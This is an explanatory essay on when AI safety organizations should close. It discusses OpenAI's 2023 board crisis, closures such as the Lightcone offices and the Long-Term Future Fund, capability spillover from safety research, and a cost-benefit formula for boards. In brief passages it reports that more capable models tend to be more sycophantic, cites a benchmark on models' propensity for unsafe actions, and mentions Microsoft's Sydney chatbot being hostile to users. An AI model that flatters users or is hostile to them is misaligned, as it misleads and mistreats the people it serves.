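# When a Safety-Focused AI Organization Should Deliberately Dissolve Itself

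## What dissolving an organization means, and which AI organizations could face the choice

A safety-focused AI organization is a charity, fund, institute or company whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Its founders assume that it will make the world safer, but they can be wrong. Research meant to make AI models safer can also make them more capable, and a respected institute that works closely with a careless developer can give that developer a better reputation than it deserves. Directors who come to believe their organization is doing this kind of harm have to consider dissolving it, even if it still has money and employees who want to stay.

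OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this question in November 2023. It was then controlled by a nonprofit board, and the nonprofit's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. On November 17 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within the week. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified under oath in October 2025 that after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would go against the mission. He said that Helen Toner, another director, replied with something to the effect that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but at the time his own answer was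 definitely no. Fortune (2026) reported that he later testified, at a trial in May 2026, that he had backed Altman's return to try to save the company.

### Dissolution, and what resembles it

The executives were warning of a collapse in which staff would walk out. A deliberate ending is slower. Dissolution is the legal end of an organization's existence, after it has paid its debts and handed on its assets. Winding down is the practical work of ending operations beforehand, which includes finishing projects or giving them to someone else, letting staff go, ending the lease, and settling bills.

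A hypothetical American nonprofit institute with 20 employees and $12 million designs tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. If its directors voted to close it, winding down might take a year. During that year the institute would still exist legally, able to sign contracts and liable for its debts, and it would dissolve only at the end.

An organization is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts. Insolvency often leads to dissolution, but by then creditors have the strongest claim on whatever is left and the directors have little to decide. The institute with $12 million is far from insolvent. A pause stops the work but keeps the legal entity. AI Safety Support, an Australian group that helped newcomers into the field, went on "indefinite pause" in this way, while the registered charity behind it continued to support several other projects. In a merger, one organization takes over another's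 assets, obligations and usually its staff. The absorbed organization may cease to exist legally while its work continues. OpenAI's directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival AI company, on the weekend after they fired Altman.

For a board worried about harm, stopping the harmful work matters more than ending the legal entity. A merger can end an organization while the harmful part of its work continues under a new name, and a pause can stop the work at once even though the organization still legally exists. Ending the legal entity still matters, because an organization that keeps its name, money and contracts can easily start again.

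### Four legal forms

Who can decide to close, and who gets what remains, depends on how the founders set the organization up.

The hypothetical institute is a nonprofit corporation. It has no owners, and a board of directors controls it. Once it has paid its creditors, the rest of its money must still go toward the charitable purpose stated in its founding documents, so the directors could not divide the $12 million among themselves or the staff.

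In a charitable trust, trustees hold and manage property under the donor's terms. They have no personal claim on it, and usually neither do the donor's heirs. The claim belongs to the public, and in the United States the state attorney general enforces it. Foundations funded by an endowment take this form more often than research groups do.

Many AI safety efforts are funds or projects housed inside another charity. The host's board controls them and the host owns their money, though it can use any restricted gifts only for the purposes donors specified. These funds and projects can close, but strictly speaking they cannot dissolve, because they are not separate legal entities.

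A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors and own whatever remains after creditors are paid. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's business has had it since 2025. Both are frontier AI companies, meaning they build some of the most capable AI models in the world. According to California Insider, OpenAI's nonprofit arm received 26% of the restructured company, Microsoft owns 27%, and investors recently valued the company at $852 billion. On those figures, the nonprofit's stake is worth about $220 billion on paper. Most of that value depends on the company staying in business, so a charity with a mission to protect humanity now has a very large financial reason to keep the company going.

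### Three reasons for closing

The most familiar reason for closing is running out of money. Another is achieving the mission, although fewer charities close for this reason than one might expect. The American foundation behind the March of Dimes raised money to fight polio, and when a vaccine arrived in 1955, it kept its fundraising network and turned to birth defects. No safety-focused AI organization can yet say that the dangers of AI are over, though a group with a narrow aim, such as passing one bill, might achieve it.

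The remaining reason to dissolve is that continuing harms the mission, and this is the hardest case to decide. An organization that runs out of money has to close, and one that completes its mission can close having succeeded. Directors who suspect harm still have money and willing staff, and reasonable people will dispute their evidence.

Very different kinds of organizations could end up in that position. A research institute's safety work may also make AI more capable, an effect called capability spillover. Lobbyists may turn AI safety into a partisan cause and lose the support of half the legislature. Many of the talented people a group recruits into safety research may end up building more powerful models at frontier AI companies. Funders pay for all of this work. A frontier AI company with a safety mission may speed up the race it hoped to slow.

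Very few have closed on such grounds. The known closures in AI safety were mostly for lack of money, starting with AI Safety Support. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, said funding was only part of the decision and, when asked for more detail, confirmed having burnt out as well. The group had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for this kind of work, and ran out of money while it waited for an answer. Hepburn learned only afterwards that the fund was itself short of money. During the wait, a private donor who could have paid for a year of operations held back, assuming the fund was silent because it had some concern about the group. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing from the closure about the quality of the group's work.

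The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, closed in 2025. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, had publicly appealed for donations, warning that the group would have to shut down without new money within 30 days. In the group's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus announced that normal operations were ending after two years for lack of funding. Kraus described a winding down, with some hope that new donations would revive the group, but did not announce a legal dissolution.

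A former employee later gave a longer list of causes. The group had hired too quickly, its staff had disagreed about direction, and funders set a high bar for advocacy because it can backfire, for instance by locking in a bad law or polarizing the issue. The funders' concern about harm brings the case close to the third reason, but it applied to advocacy in general. The former employee had heard nobody argue that this group had done more harm than good.

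Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, also closed in 2025. Between December 2023 and June 2025 its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 of them. Only 52% gave feedback straight after the first call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is roughly 126 of the 311, and they answered before they had had time to do much. Over the previous year Arkose had applied to every major funder interested in such work and to several minor ones. Its staff could have tried to remake the project to suit the funders, but with little money left and hardly any feedback from them, they preferred to close.

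In all three cases, the people closing the organization hoped someone would continue its work. Hepburn thought AI Safety Support might reopen under another person, Kraus left open the possibility of new donors, and Arkose offered to talk to anyone planning similar outreach. People who close an organization because its work does damage would be unlikely to want a successor to repeat it. So an outsider who doubts the official reason for a closure can learn a good deal from what the departing staff recommend to others.

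Two closures in 2026 fit none of the three reasons well. Longview Philanthropy announced in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that it is closing the fund of that name. Since August 2022, the fund had taken donations from more than 2,000 people and granted more than $3.5 million to work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. The team explained that running a public fund well takes sustained attention, and that Longview's strength lies in advising major donors. So the fund hadn't failed or finished its work, but its managers had a better use for their time. The Long-Term Future Fund is also closing, because its managers want to step back and do other work.

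Both funds plan a last round of grants in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Even an orderly closure, with money in hand and no quarrel, can leave a gap that others need months to fill. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, had relied on these two alone to allocate its own fund for catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible evaluators to replace them and found only one ready for assessment, a fund for nuclear weapons policy.

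The 2023 closure of the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace for people in the field, is a partial exception to the general pattern. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* explains that the team behind them closed them partly because they feared that growing the field was doing harm, though the parent organization survived.

### Why harm so seldom leads to closure

Sociologists call it goal displacement when a means to an end replaces the end. Robert Michels described it in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing mainly on the German Social Democrats. The party had built up offices, newspapers and a paid staff to bring about socialism. Michels argued that its officials came to depend on the party for their income and standing, and so grew wary of any bold action that might lead the state to crush it. Robert Merton described another way this happens in his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and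 Personality". He argued that bureaucrats follow rules because their training and careers reward them for it, and in time following the rules becomes the aim, even where it defeats the rules' purpose.

Merton's mechanism requires much less self-interest than Michels's, so it is probably the more worrying of the two for an organization full of sincere people. Under Michels's mechanism, managers at the hypothetical institute might keep quiet about a developer's failings because they need access to its models. Under Merton's, its researchers might keep publishing new tests every quarter, from habit and professional pride, long after developers had begun to use those tests to train stronger models. Neither outcome is certain, and Michels based his claim of a universal law on only a few political parties. Displacement also need not be harmful, as the March of Dimes' work on birth defects suggests.

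Staff have the strongest reasons to continue, because they would lose their jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They accused the directors of endangering the mission, the same mission Toner had appealed to in reaching the opposite conclusion. Many of them also held shares in the company, and nobody can now separate their concern for the mission from their financial interest. Sutskever also held a stake, but testified that he was not worried about losing it. Staff at a nonprofit have no shares to protect, but they do have salaries, work visas and unfinished research.

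Leaders have their reputations at stake, and they see the good their organization does up close. Any harm may consist of speeding up another laboratory's work by a few months, which nobody at the organization would observe. Green-Lowe argued that closing the Center for AI Policy would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to gain a hearing. That may well have been true, but the head of almost any organization can make the same argument, whether its work is useful or harmful, so a board should give it little weight without further evidence.

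A funder that urged a grantee to close because of harm would be admitting that its own grants had done damage. Some of the money also comes from the industry whose growth is in question. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant backed by Coefficient Giving, a large funder, and that the next wave of such money, about $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Donors who hold AI shares grow richer as the industry speeds up. This is a conflict of interest, but it is far from evidence that any of them has shielded a harmful grantee.

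Funders with doubts tend to keep them private. Arkose got very little feedback with its rejections, and often none. Its staff could only guess that funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. If a funder had concluded that Arkose's calls were doing harm, the people making them would probably never have found out.

Nobody outside the organization has to raise the question of dissolving it. A safety-focused AI organization works for the public, most of whom have never heard of it and do not pay for it, so most of them cannot take their business elsewhere as a shop's customers can when they are treated badly. Directors have legal duties to the organization and its purpose, but the officials who enforce those duties look mainly for theft, self-dealing and misuse of funds. The annual return that most American charities file with the tax authorities covers revenue,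 salaries and accomplishments but has no line for harm done to the mission.

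## How to test whether an organization is working against its own mission

No regulator asks for an account of harm to the mission, so directors have to write their own. They need to estimate the organization's harms and benefits, and how much of each would have happened if the organization had not existed or had not acted. Disputes over whether a piece of AI safety work did harm are often about this counterfactual.

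### Research that makes AI more capable

A well-documented dispute over capability spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that earn high ratings. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as safety research at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew a lot of new money into AI.

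Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that it is hard to study the more difficult problems of controlling AI until somebody has built the simple solution and seen where it fails. As for harm, he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He was also confident that others would eventually have developed it.

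Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the Lightcone offices, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano called the $10 billion unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment, which Habryka guessed at $200–500 billion for 2023. That made the increase 2–5%, which Christiano could probably accept. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 because he expected much of the new money to go straight into the most ambitious research. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

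Neither man could measure these effects, so their figures are worth little more than the arguments behind them. One argument was about who else would have done the work. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other company with such a system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. A few weeks later, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was hostile to its users. Habryka concluded from this, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that the next-best training method gave a product nobody could sell. His conclusion relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

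Habryka also recalled that people doing this research used to say it might well not happen without them. If so, its side effects might not have happened without them either. Defenders of any safety project can inconsistently take full credit for its benefits while treating its harm as inevitable.

Christiano made two concessions that matter for a board. He thought the stronger argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all. He had also expected the methods meant to follow RLHF to work on much smaller models than they did, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF while they worked on something else.

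Research can also bring less safety than it appears to. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether common safety benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, measure anything besides general ability. They combined the scores of a few dozen models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the models differed as much as possible. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and 0% would mean they were unrelated.

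Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Several safety benchmarks correlated even more closely with the overall capability score. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. Scores for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user prefers, had a correlation of −66.8% with capability, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

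An institute that spent a year raising TruthfulQA scores might therefore have produced gains that the next, larger model would have shown without that work. The study is evidence that some benefits of safety research would have come anyway, but it doesn't establish how much harm the research did, because a correlation across finished models can't establish whether safety research made any of them more capable.

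Later measurements on other benchmarks suggest a weaker link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination toward unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on applying human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. If models do not become safer as they scale, someone has to work on safety, which strengthens the case for organizations that do.

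However, the scoring method can change the result. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. When they averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, the scores correlated with a test of general knowledge at 0.71. When they counted only how often a model recognized harmless records as harmless, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 with their first nine models. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a threshold. Given Wang and colleagues' findings, a funder should hesitate to adopt such a rule, since a different scoring method or a few more models could move the same project across the threshold.

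### Credibility lent to careless developers

Safety work can remove a developer's reason for holding a product back. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that nobody could sell at a profit because it occasionally kills babies. If researchers fixed that fault but left a rarer and larger danger in place, they would have helped bring the robot to market.

A safety organization can also give a developer credibility without meaning to. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Its creators included questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, and stated that purpose plainly. Scores on the clear questions correlate strongly with capability (76.8%), yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety. The hypothetical institute runs the same risk. A developer could advertise a good result on the institute's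 tests and ignore what those tests don't measure, and a warning in the documentation would probably not prevent it.

A recommendation can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its board of jobs handpicked for their social value. A critic complained that some of these jobs, such as IT support, only helped the companies grow, and that applicants weren't warned about the companies' part in the AI race. 80,000 Hours removed one engineering job and kept most of the rest. In the discussion that followed, another reader defended safety jobs at such companies, arguing that staff there can see what is going on, talk to colleagues who build the models, and blow the whistle if necessary.

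Nobody seems to have measured whether the listings changed anyone's opinion of either company, and evidence for this kind of harm is mostly anecdotal. A board can still look for such harm. The institute, for example, could search developers' announcements and testimony to legislators for its name, and note whether developers cite it when arguing against regulation.

### Talent and money drawn from better uses

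Habryka thought that people worried about the dangers of AI had produced a very large share of the progress toward more powerful models, and had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said another explanation could be that the field attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas and would have been good at AI research anyway.

A related worry is the concentration of talent in one organization. A 2026 essay, *Have we already lost part 2 reasons for doom*, estimates that Anthropic now employs a clear majority of AI safety talent, weighted by skill, up from a plurality in 2024. Whether that wastes talent depends on what researchers can achieve there. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that, after adjusting for topic, the odds of being among the most cited 1% were about 4.5 times as high for companies' papers on generative AI as for academic ones. Researchers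 may do more influential work inside companies, or other researchers may pay more attention to papers from famous employers.

A board can easily count this harm twice. Training someone who goes on to speed up a frontier AI company belongs under harm. If a trainee does mediocre safety research but could have done better work elsewhere, nobody has been harmed, and the loss belongs under the value of what the organization's people and money could do if it closed.

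### Whether safety makes the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a far more sweeping argument in *AI Safety* that most safety work could be harmful even if it succeeds. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so a kind onlooker would refuse to give it to her.

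The version for AI has four premises. First, a serious failure, meaning something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Third, with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful by the time it first fails. Fourth, nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures.

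Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. One is that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, while destruction does not. Another is that we can limit the damage from failures rather than prevent them. They answer that this depends on the same fallible people, and that damage is harder to undo than to cause. A third reply objects to judging everything by the first failure. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village, saving it makes the first attack larger, but they should obviously still do it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about that case but doubt that the point carries over to AI, where preventing small disasters might attract investment and so bring the large one sooner.

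One online reader of Cappelen and colleagues' paper asked whether it simply assumed its conclusion, and its argument does depend mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that failure is certain without safety measures and does 10 units of damage, and that a failure with them would do 20. If failure remains certain, the measures double the expected damage. If they cut the chance of failure to 40%, the expected damage falls to 8. Another reader noted that the paper overlooks the safety measure many worried people want most, which is to stop building more powerful AI, and that measure is more like talking the climber down than providing chalk.

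A related argument is that small accidents are useful warnings, because without them the public may never support a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They add that companies could dismiss an accident as a fixable glitch, and that the most dangerous systems may give no warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, replied that they favor using accidents that happen, not causing or allowing them. On that reading, the argument gives a safety organization no reason to stop preventing accidents.

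The climber analogy is a poor reason to close the whole field, but directors can still ask whether their own work helps developers take greater risks. The institute's tests do this if developers use them to fix small faults and release a stronger model with more confidence, but not if a bad result leads a developer to hold a model back. The directors can find out which happens by following up on bad results.

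### The Lightcone offices

Habryka acted on his doubts about the field when Lightcone closed its shared office in Berkeley, California. The office had opened in August 2021 for people working on catastrophic risks and the communities around them. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, some 500 to 600 people used it, including guests. It cost about $110,000 a month, with $70,000 going to rent, about $35,000 to food and drink, and about $5,000 to contractors. The team's time cost perhaps another $75,000 a year. In January 2023, Lightcone told members that the office's last day would be March 24.

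Habryka had valued the office because he assumed that the people in it, and the wider movement they belonged to, were roughly on track to solve important problems, so free desks and lunches would multiply good work. By 2023 he no longer trusted that assumption. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had supported many such projects, had collapsed amid fraud, and he thought its dishonesty was not far from normal for the movement. He suspected that much "alignment" research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend, was capability research under a more respectable name. He also thought that Anthropic, under its plan, was asking everyone to trust its leaders and otherwise just adding a competitor to the race. He was far from certain of any of this, but he took the possibility of harm seriously enough that he could not justify spending so much on things that "pretty indiscriminately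 grow and accelerate the things around us".

His colleague Ben Pace also had more practical reasons. Running a second site took up the team's attention, and an office is hard to experiment with once people depend on it. Members had started few new projects together. Pace was also unhappy that he had chosen members over the previous year mostly by their standing in the movement, because he had come to doubt that this standing reflected good work.

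Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of three organizations based there and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each. He learned of good effects he had not known about and came away more hopeful about building something similar in the future. But he was mainly asking how the closure would affect people and how to ease it. A board would do better to hold such interviews before deciding whether to close.

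One reader objected in the comments that Lightcone's effect had been large and positive. He had come to think that making AI safe was much easier than he once believed, and so that the researchers Lightcone supported were doing valuable work. Another asked why an easier problem should mean that Lightcone in particular had helped. A third suggested that if the problem is easy, ordinary safety research helps more than it harms by speeding up AI, but if the problem is very hard, the research achieves little and still speeds up AI. On this view, whether the office did more good than harm depended on how hard the problem was, which nobody yet knew. Even the reader who had objected thought that closing the office was right.

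Lightcone went on to run Lighthaven, a venue for events and programs. By early 2025 the venue was a priority, and a reader asked how that fit with the earlier fear of doing harm. The team answered that Lighthaven charges for most things, so people have less reason to flatter their hosts. It also has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, and the team feels good about supporting each of them, whereas more than 100 people had lasting access to the offices. In effect, Lightcone had concluded that its mistake was supporting people indiscriminately, and that running its own venue was still worthwhile. It never published an estimate of the harm the offices had done, and one would have been very hard to make because the offices had so many users, each with a different effect on the world.

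### A test for continuing or closing

A board can be more explicit than Lightcone was. Let B be the benefit an organization's work brings in a year and H the harm. Let b be the share of the benefit that would occur without the organization, and h the share of the harm. R is the good that its staff and money would do elsewhere in a year, and C is the cost of closing, spread over the years the organization would otherwise have run. It should continue if

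(1 − b)B − (1 − h)H > R − C

The left side is the good the organization adds minus the harm it adds, and the right side is what the world would gain from its closing minus the losses closing would cause.

Suppose the directors of the hypothetical institute settle on B = 10, H = 6, R = 3 and C = 0.5. Closing is then worth 2.5 points, and continuing has to be worth more. The size of a point is arbitrary, but it has to be the same for every term, so the directors must decide how much added safety would make up for, say, bringing dangerous AI a week closer.

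| b | h | Benefit added | Harm added | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | Continue |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Close |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Close |

The institute does the same work in every row. The rows differ only in what the directors believe would happen if it closed, and that is enough to reverse the decision. In the last row, the institute does more good than harm but should still close, because its people and money would do more good elsewhere. Directors who ask only whether the institute does more good than harm would miss this.

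The top row is suspect because it is based on the assumption that other people would have caused most of the harm anyway but produced only half of the benefit, which is the inconsistency Habryka complained of. Such a gap can be justified, for example if developers have plenty of other tests to train on but nobody else has the institute's access to unreleased models. Without a reason like that, the directors should start by setting b and h equal. On these figures, the institute would then continue only if less than 37.5% of its effects, good and bad, would have occurred without it.

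If the directors cannot decide between the top row and the middle one, continuing has the better expected result only if they are at least about 66% confident in the top row. They may prefer to debate a single number, the share of the institute's harm that would have happened anyway. With b at 0.5, the institute should continue if that share is at least 59%.

The institute could check some of this by listing every test it has published and looking up how soon another group released an equivalent. If others usually followed within a few months, b is high. It could also ask developers which tests they train on and what they would use instead. For a frontier AI company, h depends largely on how its rivals would respond to its exit, which is much harder to estimate.

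### A program closed after a trial

Evidence Action, a charity that runs programs for poor people abroad, could directly measure what would have happened without its work. Its program No Lean Season helped poor laborers in northern Bangladesh pay for travel to find work in the hungry months, when farms have none. The early evidence was very good. *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022) reports that in pilots the offer raised temporary migration by 25 to 40 percentage points. IGC's *Encouraging seasonal migration to mitigate the consequences of a seasonal famine* adds that migrants' households ate 550 to 700 more calories per person a day.

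In 2017 the program expanded to almost 700 villages, alongside a randomized trial. The trial compared people who got the offer with similar people who did not, which shows what would have happened anyway, the quantity b. At this scale the program did not increase migration, and so did not raise incomes or consumption.

That result alone did not end the program. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* (2019) explains that the charity blamed poor implementation, changed the design and began another trial, but stopped raising money for the program in November 2018. In February 2019 it learned of allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe officials. Investigators could not confirm them, though the charity had already ended the partnership. Finding a new partner and making up the lost progress might have taken one or two years, and Evidence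 Action judged that the effort would do more good in its other programs. In the formula's terms, the trial had lowered the charity's estimate of the benefit, and R was the deciding factor. The charity said that travel subsidies might still work.

The charity also tested whether its program had caused harm. In January 2019 a truck fell on a shelter where migrant workers were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five of them came from households in the program, including four boys aged 15 to 17, whom its rules should have excluded. The charity checked its 2014, 2017 and 2018 trials and found no evidence that the program had increased underage migration. Few organizations check so directly whether a harm would have happened without them. The accident did not drive the charity's decision to close the program.

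Some AI safety organizations can run trials on parts of their work, though none can observe what would have happened if it had never existed. For example, a training program with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones by lottery. Two years later, it could compare how many of the admitted and rejected applicants from the lottery were doing safety research and how many were building more powerful models.

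### Who should run the test

Staff know the most about the organization's work, but they have jobs to protect and can overlook the harm it does. Insiders can also overestimate the harm, especially when they are exhausted. Habryka first wrote down many of his reasons in October 2022, before FTX collapsed, when he felt doom about many things and had lost his sense of direction. He suspected that part of his unease came from watching his social world grow more professional and less like the one he had enjoyed, and that people in that position tend to find elaborate justifications. His reasons may still have been good.

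Outside checks on AI safety research are rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers are a small sample, and most research in any field goes unreplicated. Still, a board that wants an independent view of its institute's research will probably have to commission one.

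Global health charities are better served by outside evaluators. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, reviewed trials of migration subsidies in *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh*, found the results mixed, and did not treat the subsidies as a priority. Evidence Action also left the trials to outside researchers. Its chief executive, Kanika Bahl, told Apolitical in *Scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints* that the organization discovered the failure by testing at a scale unusual for a charity.

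The institute could sensibly have its staff describe what the work does, since nobody else can, and pay an outsider to estimate b and h. The outsider should understand AI research, earn the same fee whatever the answer, and not be hoping to inherit the institute's grants. The directors should write down their own estimates before they see anyone else's, then do it again a few months later, because estimates that change with their mood are of little use. If their figures and the outsider's lead to different decisions, the directors can work out which number causes the difference and focus their remaining effort on it.

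## Choosing between dissolution, a pause, a merger and a change of work

Directors who calculate that closing would be better than continuing have learned that their organization's present work is a poor use of its people and money. Moving the staff to different work or having other people take over the present work might still be better than dissolving.

Lawyers Alliance for New York's *Dissolving a New York Not-For-Profit Corporation* (2026) lists several options to consider before dissolving: asking funders for more support, cutting staff or refocusing programs, merging, and reorganizing under bankruptcy law. The list is mainly useful to charities in financial trouble. Directors worried that their organization is causing harm need a different list, because more money would let a harmful organization do more harm.

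### Remedies short of dissolution

Stopping one program is the smallest change, and it works when the harm comes from something the organization can do without, which is how Lightcone saw its offices. If developers train their models on the hypothetical institute's published tests, the institute could stop publishing them and test models privately for governments. But the people who favored publishing would still work there and might spend the freed money on something similar.

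A pause stops the harm while the directors find out more, but it doesn't remove the cause. It makes most sense when the suspected harm is serious and a few months of investigation could show whether it is real.

An organization can also keep its staff, money and name but change its work. This removes harm caused by the method or subject of the old work. If the institute stopped designing tests and studied liability law instead, developers could not use its new work to improve their models. But it would still have the same leaders, and if they had kept quiet about a developer's failings to protect their access to its models, they might be just as timid about the next group they depended on.

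A merger puts the staff and their projects under another board. That can fix poor management, or end wasteful competition between two groups for the same donors and researchers. But a merger is a bad solution when the work itself causes harm, because the merged organization may do more of it.

Transferring the assets to a successor removes the old leadership and usually the old name. This suits an organization whose work is sound but whose leaders are not, or whose reputation no longer matches what it does. The law limits the choice of successor, and a successor that takes over harmful work will presumably continue the harm.

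Dissolution is the right remedy when the source of the harm would survive a pause, a merger and a change of work. Sometimes that source is the organization's existence or name. For example, a safety council set up by AI companies may let its members claim that someone is overseeing them, regardless of what the council does. The source can also be the organization's structure. An institute that gets all its money from one developer will tend to favor that developer in any line of work.

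Directors who have twice promised to change course and failed to do so should not expect anyone to believe a third promise. Replacing them would be less drastic than dissolving the organization, but it is hard at the many nonprofits where directors choose their own successors, because the directors who failed would control the decision.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is a recent example of passing money and work to a successor. According to EA Funds, the grant-making program it belonged to, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. Many organizations and projects got their first funding from it.

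In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for closing it besides the managers' wish to do other work. Few others made grants for AI safety in 2017, but several funders now do so in high volume. He thought the field lacked people who could notice important ideas that others had overlooked, and that full-time grant-makers seldom develop this ability because they spend too little time on technical work or building organizations.

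Another reason was that many of the grants that most excited Parikh were hard for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, to handle. They went to individuals, to for-profit companies, or to work close to policy and advocacy, so they took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the host to legal risk. The host could easily handle most other grants, and Parikh found himself considering only those. He called this a reasonable trade-off for the host, but he didn't want to make it himself. The host did not forbid the harder grants, and the new fund can still make them.

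Parikh decided not to pass the fund's name to a new team because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. A new team using the name would have started with a reputation it had not earned, for better or worse. EA Funds therefore launched the Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin, who can build his own record.

About $3.7 million remained. The old managers kept control of up to three-quarters, about $2.8 million, and the other $0.9 million went to the new fund as a first grant. Most of the managers' share will go through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka, one of the old managers, recently started. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, worth at most about $140,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader welcomed this but pointed out that the larger conflict is over who receives the grants, because in such a small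 field the managers will often be judging friends and former colleagues.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund was mostly a transfer. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says the new fund was launched "in its stead". The new fund has the same host and plans to focus even more on the same kind of small, early grants. Parikh advises it, and his team may pass on promising applications if the applicants agree. The team, the name and some of the scope are new. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* calls the new fund a successor, but Giving What We Can will not rely on its evaluation of the old fund and plans to assess the new one in early 2027. The old fund's reputation has therefore ended, as Parikh wanted.

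That was a sensible result for a fund whose managers thought its work was good. If the fund had been doing harm, for instance by helping careless projects start, closing it this way would have achieved very little, because all of the remaining money is going to similar work.

### Two organizations that achieved their aims

Freedom to Marry campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States until the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide on June 26, 2015. The next morning, its founder, Evan Wolfson, met with his team to plan the group's closure. He told Associations Now (2015) that the group had been created for one specific goal and had now reached it. Most of the 30 or so staff were to leave by December and the rest in February.

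The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2015) reported that by October the group had closed its Washington office and stopped taking donations through its website, and that other nonprofits had hired some of its staff. The group gave its archives to Yale University and arranged an oral history at Berkeley. Dallas Voice reported that the group also built a website of lessons and materials for other movements.

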